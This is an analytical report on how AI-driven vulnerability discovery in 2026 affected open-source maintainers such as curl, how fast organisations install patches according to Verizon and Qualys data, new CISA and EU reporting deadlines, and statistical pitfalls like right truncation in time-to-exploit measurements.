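But a fingerprint can't show that a hidden finding is real, and some of the numbers conflict. The dashboard counts 629 patches, while the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) relies on the ledger. Garrity, its author, calls 217 fixes for 37,966 findings a "staggering failure" and adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over about the same period. The dashboard's count is probably closer to the truth, because Garrity also counts 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes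 in the ledger, and maintainers seldom publish a CVE before they have a fix. That tally may include flaws from outside the dashboard's programme, however. Using the ledger's figure would lower the patched share from 12.4% to 4.3% and make the backlog larger.

The share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed rose from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November, which is harder to explain. Over that period, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, but the number of confirmed ones rose by 1,433. New reviews alone can't account for this, so Anthropic must have changed or removed some of its older results. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic explained the lower totals for reports and acknowledgements but didn't mention this change. The change doesn't affect the count of patches, but it does support Schneier's complaint that outsiders have to take too much on trust.

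### Companies that fix their own code

Fixes come much faster where the finder and the fixer work for the same organisation. Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws described earlier in a single release. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, which companies use to scan their own programs and generate proposed fixes. In three weeks, its customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate on the open-source dashboard. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes.

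These figures count fixes but don't show how quickly they were made. Anthropic did not publish how many flaws the Claude Security customers had found, so the share they patched can't be calculated and compared with the dashboard's 12.4%. A firm that fixes 100 of its 1,000 flaws adds as much to the total as a firm that has only 100 and fixes them all. Anthropic also did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many companies took part.

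Anthropic's explanation for the contrast is still reasonable. An enterprise chooses which flaws to fix and can assign paid staff to the work. Reports of open-source flaws usually go to volunteers, who get them from strangers, have to check whether the flaws are real, and then work through coordinated disclosure. Some open-source projects have paid developers, so the two groups aren't entirely distinct.

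### What the reports cost a small team

The best account of what it is like to receive security reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. In 2025 the problem was "slop", plausible reports of flaws that an AI model had made up. Maintainers had to spend time disproving each one. In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty, the cash reward for valid reports, to remove the incentive to submit slop.

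By autumn the problem had changed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts, Stenberg writes that slop reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and describes the current challenge as "high volume, high quality". Curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports in a few months, all made with some help from AI. Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who must produce a fix, a test and perhaps an advisory for a real flaw instead of just rejecting the report. Publishing a fix also brings in more reports, because researchers immediately use their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the patch.

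Curl's maintainers responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break they called the *curl summer of bliss*. Since 26 October they have asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity on a public page, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but sees no way around it. Stenberg also thinks that refusing to deal with minor flaws wouldn't help, because somebody else could then issue a CVE number through the CVE Program's appeals process.

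In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its review firms could not keep up. It therefore began offering projects a faster service, OSS Scanner, which sends them reports that no person has checked. Curl joined, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email.

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
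| Vulnerability (all of low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. But only 11% described what curl considers a vulnerability, so a maintainer can confirm most findings and still think most of them unimportant. The 11% figure is surely too low for open-source software in general, because curl has been searched for flaws unusually thoroughly, Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and the project recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. Garrity found a milder version of the same disagreement in the August ledger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

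When Stenberg wrote about the batch, 11 of the 41 real problems still had no fix. Many of the reports came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the long report and write the fix. A later section covers how much of this work AI can take over.

Curl's maintainers can move quickly when a flaw is serious. On 15 September they received a report of one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run commands on the computer of someone uploading a file to that server. According to *Scrutinize our assessments*, the security team confirmed the flaw within hours and released the next version six weeks after the previous one instead of eight. The team didn't release it sooner because it feared introducing new mistakes. A maintainer's speed therefore depends on severity and the release schedule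 as well as the number of reports, and an average over all flaws hides this.

Two new efforts aim to help maintainers. In June about 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, started Akrites, a shared team that handles security reports for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Neither had visibly changed the number of patches per day by November. Pressure on maintainers will increase from January 2027, when Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines and aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, down from 30. A maintainer who is working on a fix can ask for 14 extra days. The shorter deadlines do not apply to unreviewed findings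 like the ones that curl received.

### The US vulnerability database

Work on a flaw continues after the maintainer publishes it. NIST, the US standards agency, takes entries from the CVE catalogue and adds severity scores and lists of affected products in its National Vulnerability Database. Security staff call this enrichment, and many scanning tools depend on it. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE. Garrity counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November, or about 300 a day.

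*Policy Pulse* reported in June that an amendment proposed for the 2027 US defence bill would make enrichment part of the CVE Program's formal mission and require CISA and NIST to write a joint plan for modernising the program. Until somebody takes over the work, more flaws will reach the public with a fix but no independent score. Curl, for example, publishes no scores on the standard severity scale and leaves that to others. Without a score, a company with hundreds of updates waiting has to find another way to decide which to install first.

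## How fast do organisations install the fixes?

A published patch protects a machine only after somebody installs it. The organisations that install patches usually had no part in finding or fixing the flaw, and a large one may run thousands of affected machines. The best records of how long this takes come from companies that sell vulnerability scanners, programs that check a customer's machines for software with known flaws. Each record opens when the scanner detects a flaw on a machine and closes when the flaw is gone.

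### The Verizon and Qualys figures

Verizon's 2026 edition of its yearly data breach study covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the study's patching figures for 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reported that exploited flaws also became the most common way into a victim's network, accounting for 31% of known cases, up from 20%.

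The surge in AI discovery can't explain this slowdown, because the data end before the surge began. Organisations were already falling behind when the extra flaws were found in 2026.

Qualys, which sells scanning and patching software, supplied Verizon with just over a billion records and published a longer analysis in *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. Each record, or "instance", is one KEV flaw on one machine, so a flaw on 400 laptops makes 400 instances. The table shows the share of instances still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October.

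| Days since KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Organisations' record on installing fixes within 28 days improved each year until 2024–25, when it fell back to its level of two years before. KEV flaws are only about one in 200 published CVEs, and security teams have the most reason to fix them quickly, so ordinary flaws probably stay open longer.

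Part of the setback happened before CISA listed the flaws. Organisations had closed 20% of instances by the end of the listing day in 2023–24, but only 14% in 2024–25. That difference accounts for about two thirds of the eight-point gap on day 7. Organisations may have patched more slowly, or CISA may have listed flaws sooner and left them less time to patch beforehand. Patching also slowed after listing. Of the instances open on the listing day, 34% were still open on day 28 in 2023–24, compared with 41% in 2024–25.

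The 9% in the bottom right corner is less reliable. Qualys treats it as about 47 million instances that organisations will never fix through their normal procedures. But Qualys published the figure in May 2026, when a flaw listed in October 2025 was less than eight months old. Qualys counts 47.3 million instances as open on day 364 and 47.1 million as open when observation ended, so it seems to have counted every unclosed instance as open on day 364, however recent it was. For the previous year, 4.4 million of the 15.1 million instances open on day 364 closed later. Qualys warns that short follow-up may make the long-term figures look modestly better than they are, but this way of counting makes them look worse. The day-28 figures are barely affected.

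### How the median can be both 9 days and 43

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Saeed Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, reports that the median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days. Verizon's median rose from 32 days to 43 over the same two years. Both figures can be right because Qualys counts machines and Verizon counts flaws.

Suppose a company has ten machines with the same flaw. It patches six of them on day 9, three on day 20 and the last on day 43. The median time to patch a machine is 9 days, but the company does not finish until day 43. If it never patches the last machine, the median for the nine patched machines is still 9 days, and the flaw is not counted among those fully remediated.

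Qualys' 9-day figure covers only instances that were eventually closed. Verizon's 43-day median must also leave out open cases, because organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws, and a median over all of them can't be calculated until half are patched. Anthropic's two-week average for open-source patches likewise covers only the minority of fixes that were finished.

The steady 9 days also depends on measuring from detection. Measured from KEV listing instead, the median for closed instances rose from 10 days to 13. The mean from detection fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, but this may not reflect faster fixing, because the latest year's mean excludes its slowest instances, which had not closed yet.

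A few machines that are patched late can account for most of the exposure. Qualys measures exposure in "exposure-days", the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each stays vulnerable, which is the area under the survival curve. Its example is Follina, a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. After disclosure it accumulated some 6,200 exposure-days in the first 23 days, while it was patching fastest, and another 14,600 afterwards, or 70% of the post-disclosure total. About 15 machines were still vulnerable a year later.

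### More instances to close

A smaller share of instances was still open on day 28 in 2024–25 than in 2021–22, but the number still open was six times as large.

| Year | Instances | Share open on day 28 | Number open on day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68.7 million | 44.6% | 30.6 million |
| 2022–23 | 120.8 million | 34.8% | 42.0 million |
| 2023–24 | 295.8 million | 27.0% | 79.8 million |
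| 2024–25 | 527.3 million | 35.0% | 184.3 million |

In the last year the number open on day 28 grew by about 105 million. The larger load would have added about 63 million even if the share had stayed at 27%. The worsening share added the other 42 million.

*Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes a flood of findings combined with stagnant productivity in fixing them. In Qualys' records, though, organisations closed 343 million instances within 28 days of listing in 2024–25, up 59% from 216 million, while the load rose 78%.

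The growth in instances also overstates the growth in work, since an administrator can update a thousand laptops with one command. According to CISO Platform, a community site for security managers, the median organisation in Verizon's study had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up 45% from 11. Some of the growth in instances may also come from Qualys covering more organisations. Qualys partly attributes the rise to this in the main text of its report, but says in the appendix that the number of organisations grew only modestly.

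### Is there a fixed upper speed?

Verizon suggested that the data might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for remediation, a theoretical limit on how fast organisations can patch. It wrote that organisations at their best fix 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. Tod Beardsley, a former section chief at CISA, agrees in runZero's *Beyond Bugs* that no large organisation can patch everything in a week with current tools and processes, and concludes that choosing what to patch matters most.

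In each of the four years, between 58% and 64% of instances were still open seven days after detection, despite new tools and more pressure from regulators. This lack of change is the evidence for a limit on how fast organisations can install fixes.

But this steadiness is evidence against a limit on how much organisations can patch. The load grew 7.7-fold in those years, so a constant share means organisations went from closing roughly 26 million instances in the first week to 210 million. If staff could handle only a fixed number per week, the share would have fallen sharply. A fixed delay fits better. Many organisations install updates in scheduled maintenance windows, and a patch that misses one waits for the next, regardless of how many other patches are waiting.

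The difference affects forecasts because, with a fixed delay, twice as many flaws means about twice as many open at any time, whereas with fixed capacity, the backlog can grow without limit once flaws arrive faster than organisations can install fixes, as a later section explains. Qualys' first-week figures are consistent with a fixed delay, but the worse results on day 28 in 2024–25 suggest that limited capacity may also be starting to slow installation.

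An average over all machines is also a poor guide to how fast any one kind can be patched. Qualys looked separately at 52 well-known KEV flaws, chosen because it had complete records of their exploitation. For flaws on laptops and other end-user machines, the median time to close was consistently under 14 days, even when a single flaw had more than 12 million instances. For Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment, the median was 232 days. Qualys attributes the shorter times to automated patching.

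Browsers and phones that update themselves go furthest in this direction, because their users don't have to decide anything. Qualys' end-user category only roughly represents them, and its 14 days is far from immediate, but it shows that patching speed depends on how updates reach the machine.

In 2024–25, some organisations closed 63.7 million instances of flaws before those flaws reached the KEV list. That was 30% more than a year earlier, but the share of all instances closed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1% because the total number grew faster. Abbasi credits organisations that watch for signs of likely exploitation and act early, and some surely do. However, a company that installs every update as soon as it comes out would produce the same data, and so would a slower one if CISA took months to list the flaw.

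Synack (2026), which sells security testing, reported that its customers' mean remediation time fell by 47% in 2025. *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives averages of 63 days in 2024 and 38 days in 2025, a fall of only 40%. This 25-day fall matches the improvement Synack reports for critical flaws alone, so the averages may not cover the same cases as the 47% figure.

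Either figure would be a large improvement, but neither is a good test of the proposed limit. Nearly three quarters of Synack's 11,000 findings were injection flaws or broken access control, which often occur in a company's own web applications. The company can fix those by changing its own code, without installing anyone else's patch. Synack's customers also pay for frequent testing, so they probably care more about security than most companies do.

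Nearly everyone who interprets these data sells security products or services. Qualys concludes that organisations need automated remediation, which is its product. Synack credits continuous testing, which it sells, and runZero, where Beardsley works, sells software for finding an organisation's machines. Tenable, which also contributed data to Verizon, recommends its own platform in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) argues that the usual advice to patch faster matches what vendors already sell, and that detecting intruders gets too little attention. The companies' counts are more trustworthy than their conclusions, particularly when a company publishes enough counts for readers to check its claims, as Qualys does.

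### What takes the time

Before it can install a fix, an organisation has to know that it owns an affected machine. Qualys says organisations can miss forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department. Synack and the analyst firm Omdia found that companies test only about 32% of the systems an attacker could reach. Qualys' curves leave out machines that nobody scans, so organisations probably install fixes more slowly than the curves show.

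Then somebody has to test the patch, because an update can break the programs that depend on the machine. Installing it may also require a restart. That takes a few minutes on a laptop, but restarting a company's main router or database may stop the business, so the owner waits for an approved maintenance window. This largely explains why back-office systems are patched so slowly. The median time to patch was 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 116 days for one in Veeam's backup software.

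Tenable found that patching was similarly uneven across products. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched. Development tools were the worst, followed by software for running virtual machines.

Unclear ownership adds more delay. The security team finds the flaw, but another department or an outside supplier often runs the machine. Fixes can take months even when there is no patch to test. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts, half of all findings took close to eight months to fix, according to Verizon figures reported by Help Net Security.

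Some machines can't be updated. The manufacturer may have stopped supporting them, or an old program the organisation needs may not run on the newer version. The organisation can then isolate the machine or block the attack with a firewall rule. This may remove most of the danger, but the scanner still counts the flaw as open. Qualys' curves therefore overstate how many machines an attacker could break into, though nobody knows by how much.

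Many firms don't try to patch quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that neglect can look rational to a firm that thinks attackers won't target it, especially since firms rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers. If AI makes attacks cheaper, more of these firms become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect many to invest in security only after suffering substantial damage.

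### Do legal deadlines help?

In the United States, CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. A 2021 directive, BOD 22-01, created the KEV catalogue and set deadlines for patching the flaws listed there. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek.

Qualys' figures improved over the next two years, but it's unclear whether the catalogue helped. The first year was unusual because organisations faced a large batch of listed flaws at once, and Qualys doesn't separate federal agencies from customers who had no legal deadline. Patching then slowed in 2024–25, while the same directive was in force.

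CISA replaced the old deadlines on 10 June 2026. One reason given in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is that attackers using AI may exploit flaws sooner after a patch is released. The new deadline depends on whether the flaw is in KEV, whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or partial control. The combinations below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

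| Publicly reachable | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
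| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

A three-day deadline is very demanding, given that organisations in Qualys' data still had about 60% of KEV instances open a week after detection. But the directive also reduces the number of urgent fixes, since many flaws can wait 60 days or until the next upgrade. It also gives agencies a reason to take servers off the internet, because doing so moves the deadline for the worst kind of unlisted flaw from 3 days to 60. Agencies have to know which machines are exposed, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that they must update their lists of exposed addresses every quarter.

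It is too early to say whether the new rules work. According to CyberScoop, agencies have 180 days to start meeting the deadlines, which gives them until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead of users. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. These duties also cover products already on the market, while most of the law's other requirements start in December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience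 Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

None of these reporting deadlines requires anyone to install a patch, or even to release one by a certain day, because the 14 days begin only once a fix exists. The duty to report may still put more pressure on companies to fix flaws, according to *Get Ready*, a briefing for the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). That pressure would first speed up the release of patches. A hospital with an old server would still have to find the server, test the update and arrange the downtime.

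## How fast do attackers exploit flaws, and how reliable are the figures?

Organisations take weeks to install most fixes. This delay matters more the sooner attackers exploit a flaw, and published estimates of when they do range from a week before the patch to almost ten months after disclosure. The estimates differ because analysts include different flaws and measure the time between different events. Some of the steepest reported declines in the time to exploitation come partly from comparing old flaws, which attackers have had years to exploit, with new ones.

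### Six measurements of time to exploit

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the lowest figure. It measures the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation, counting only flaws that attackers have used. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

The Zero Day Clock, a website that plots time to exploitation by year, counts from when a flaw's CVE entry appears in the US vulnerability database. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a median of 771 days for flaws with 2018 CVE numbers and zero days for those with 2025 numbers. Garrity, at VulnCheck, groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, however old the flaws are. Their median age fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

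Two other sources measure the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* covers only newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity, while Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (2026) covers the whole catalogue. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combine several catalogues with other records of attacks.

| Source | Flaws included | Start | End | Result |
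|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws, by year | Patch release | First known exploitation | Mean: 63 days (2018), −1 (2024), −7 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws, by year of CVE number | CVE publication | Earliest exploitation date in its sources | Median: 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
| Garrity | Flaws of any age first known as exploited in the period | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median: 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
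| Rapid7 | Newly disclosed, high or critical severity | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median: 8.5 days (2024), 5 (2025) |
| Heaton | All 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median: 242 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 flaws with exploitation recorded after disclosure | Disclosure | Earliest record of exploitation | Median: 298 days |

Rapid7 and Heaton use the same start and end dates, but Rapid7's median is 5 days and Heaton's is 242. Rapid7 counts only new flaws, so it would leave out a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2025. Such delays are common. Heaton found that 45% of CISA's entries came more than a year after publication, and a quarter came after more than 1,348 days. The median can therefore be short for new flaws and long for all flaws.

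Estimates of the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before defenders had any warning vary just as widely. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports Mandiant's figure for 2023 as 70% (97 of 138 flaws), counting exploitation before the patch. The Zero Day Clock's figure for 2025 is 54%, counting exploitation up to and including the day of CVE publication. By the same definition, VulnCheck's figure is 29% for 2025 and Heaton's is 13% for all years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count only exploitation that clearly came before disclosure, and their figure is 3% (69 of 2,458 cases).

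### How a mean can be negative

A mean time to exploit of −7 days doesn't imply that attackers typically have a week's head start. For example, five hypothetical flaws might have times to exploit of −60, −3, 1, 5 and 22 days, where a negative number means that attackers struck before the patch. The mean is −7 days, but the median is +1 day, and attackers exploited three of the five flaws only after the patch.

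The mean can also fall because zero-days make up a larger share of the flaws, even if attackers exploit neither zero-days nor n-days any faster. If zero-days average −20 days and n-days average +50, the overall mean is +15 with equal numbers of each, but +1 if 70% are zero-days. Help Net Security gives a growing share of zero-days as one reason Mandiant's mean dropped from 32 days in 2021–22 to 5 in 2023.

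That explanation doesn't seem to work for the later fall to −7 days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, and Google counted 127 exploited flaws in total. If the two counts cover the same kind of flaw, zero-days made up 71% of the total, almost exactly the 2023 share. The average timing must then have changed among the zero-days, the other flaws or both. A few cases would be enough to cause this, since a single flaw that attackers had used for a year before its patch would lower the mean for all 127 by almost three days.

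### Right truncation

Right truncation makes attackers seem to exploit recent flaws faster, because the slow attacks on those flaws haven't happened yet. When analysts group flaws by year of disclosure, this bias can create a dramatic trend toward faster exploitation even if attackers haven't sped up.

Suppose that attackers eventually exploit every flaw in a group, after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 days. The share they have exploited by day *t* is

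F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/400),

and the true median is 400 × ln 2, or 277 days. An analyst who looks after *T* days sees only the flaws exploited so far, and the median of those is the day on which F(*t*) reaches half of F(*T*). Solving for *t* gives

observed median = −400 × ln(1 − F(*T*)/2).

After 100 days attackers have exploited 22% of the flaws. Half of that is 11%, which they had reached by day 47.

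| Days watched | Share exploited so far | Observed median |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99% | 275 days |
| 730 | 84% | 217 days |
| 365 | 60% | 142 days |
| 100 | 22% | 47 days |

If the analyst plots these groups by year, from oldest to newest, time to exploit appears to fall from 275 days to 47, even though attackers behaved identically throughout.

The simplest correction is to follow every group for the same number of days. In the example, attackers exploit 7% of every group within 30 days. Most real flaws are never exploited, so the denominator for real data has to be all the flaws published in the period.

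A statistician can instead fit a curve that allows for the missing cases, but a short follow-up provides little information about them. In a 100-day follow-up, the exploited flaws would have a mean delay of 47.9 days if the true mean were 400 days, and 49.6 days if it were 2,000. Few real datasets are precise enough to detect that 1.7-day difference.

Truncation badly distorts the Zero Day Clock, which compares flaws from 2018 with flaws a few months old. It can also distort Rapid7's series. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that Rapid7 found an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation across 43 newly exploited flaws in the third quarter of 2026. An average that low is possible only if the group leaves out old flaws, and a report published in October can't include a September flaw that attackers will first use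 in December. Mandiant's latest year has the same weakness to a lesser degree, and Mandiant calls the −7 an estimate.

Charrier and colleagues warn that secret attacks can take months to come to light, so data on recent groups of flaws also miss some of the earliest exploitation. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), for example, describes attacks on a flaw from five internet addresses 42 days before researchers published it. Missing early attacks makes exploitation of recent flaws look slower, which offsets the bias from truncation to an extent nobody has measured.

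Truncation doesn't affect VulnCheck's fall from 120 days to 80, because Garrity groups flaws by the date of exploitation and includes them at any age. But this method can lower the median age when the number of flaws published each year grows quickly, because newer flaws then make up more of those available to attackers. If publication in the example grew by 45% a year, the median age of newly exploited flaws would settle at 197 days instead of 277, even though attackers would exploit each flaw no sooner.

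### The Zero Day Clock's rules and its critics

Zero Day Clock has changed its rules. On an earlier page, it used the earliest date from any of several sources, including the day someone created a GitHub page for demonstration attack code, so a flaw could count as exploited even if nobody had used it in an attack. The site also set all negative times to zero before taking the median.

The later guide includes only flaws that CISA or VulnCheck lists as exploited. It drops any time to exploit below −180 days, on the grounds that such values mostly come from CVE numbers assigned long after the event. It groups flaws by the year in their CVE numbers and also reports a trimmed mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values.

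The table gives the guide's figures. An audit on 11 May 2026 confirmed that the calculations behind them followed the rules, but did not check whether the underlying dates were right.

| Year of CVE number | Flaws | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Exploited by publication day | Same share if only the time watched had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 22% |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 23% |
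| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 24% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 26% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 29% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 33% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 40% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | 57% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 86% |

The last column is a rough calculation of what truncation alone would do, and does not come from the Clock. It assumes that in every year attackers exploit 19% of the flaws by publication day, as in the Clock's 2018 row, and exploit the rest after exponentially distributed delays averaging 1,600 days, which reproduces the 2018 median. It also assumes that each year's flaws start in the middle of the period covered, and it counts only attacks up to the day of the audit. Even for 2018 the calculated share is above 19%, because the slowest attacks on that year's flaws had not happened by then.

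Truncation alone could therefore account for the shares in 2025 and 2026, and for more than half of the rise up to 2024. The underlying counts support this. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of flaws exploited by publication day rose from 48% to 54%, but the number of such flaws fell from about 298 to 261. The share rose only because the number exploited later fell from about 322 to 222, and many of the later attacks on 2025's flaws had yet to happen.

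The medians for 2024, however, differ widely. The same calculation gives about 90 days, while the Clock gives half a day. Either attackers got faster in the years up to 2024, or the catalogues began to record attacks sooner.

Brian Martin, who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, favours the second explanation. In jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock*, Martin points out that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. CISA's catalogue began in November 2021. If a flaw published on 1 July 2018 was attacked within a week, but its only recorded exploitation date is its listing on the catalogue's first day, its time to exploit is calculated as 1,221 days. The Clock tries to correct this for older flaws by using dates from VulnCheck's database of exploit code, but its figures for the early years then partly measure when attack code was published, while those for later years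 measure when attacks happened.

Martin also found that the site defined the interval in two ways. One definition ran from CVE publication to confirmed exploitation, the other from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. These can differ greatly, because a CVE entry may appear long after the flaw became public. Suppose a vendor publishes a flaw and its fix on 1 March, attacks begin on 10 March, and the CVE entry appears on 20 March. The Clock would record −10 days and count the flaw as a zero-day, even though defenders had the patch for nine days before the first attack.

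When Martin checked, the Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB listed 89. Martin has a rival product to defend, but Google's count of 78 is close to VulnDB's. The Clock's total is higher partly because it includes every flaw exploited on the day of publication. Martin supports the project's idea and mainly wants better dates and more prominent warnings. The Clock also projects its curve forward, which a later section examines.

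### What an exploitation date records

Better dates are hard to get from public data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's study found few patch dates and no vendor report dates, and its exploitation dates are also unreliable. Of 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 are the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 are first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks on themselves. Also, 1,041 of the dates fall on days when somebody added a large batch of flaws at once, often years after the attacks began.

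Small errors in such data can create or remove a trend. In the first version of the study, 458 flaws appeared to have been attacked before disclosure. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy stopped counting the publication of exploit code as an attack, 86 remained. They then noticed that one catalogue had filled in 11% of its listing dates with the time the CVE entry appeared. If they had accepted those dates, the final count would have been 157 instead of 69, mostly because of timestamp differences of less than a second.

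The patch dates are imprecise too. The study's median of 7.6 days from exploitation to patch is based on 59 flaws. For these, the first recorded fix often came from a company that redistributes the software, which can be months after the original release. For another 307 flaws, the recorded patch came first, by a median of 188 days. According to the recorded dates, the patch came before exploitation in 84% of the cases where the order is known. The true share must be lower, because a catalogue can list a flaw long after the first attack.

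VulnCheck's figures depend on similar choices. VulnCheck itself assigned the CVE numbers for 34 of the 495 flaws that were first reported as exploited in the first half of 2026. If it assigned some of those numbers because attackers were already using the flaws, those flaws count as exploited on or before publication day, however fast or slow the attackers were.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

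The number of exploited flaws has risen, but by much less than the number disclosed. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while CVE publication grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%, from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so part of that fall may reverse once they have had time to use the flaws disclosed in 2026.

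Garrity also counts exploited CVEs over a fixed follow-up period, which largely avoids that objection. About 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 were known to have been exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Over 35,000 CVEs were published in that half-year, so about 0.6% were known to have been exploited within a month. The share was roughly 0.8% in the previous half-year, if about the same number were exploited then.

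Google found a larger increase than VulnCheck. Greig reports that Google counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google's count includes July and August, when disclosures peaked, and VulnCheck's doesn't, so exploitation may have picked up over the summer. Google also counts far fewer flaws than VulnCheck. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for the first half of the year are in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins.

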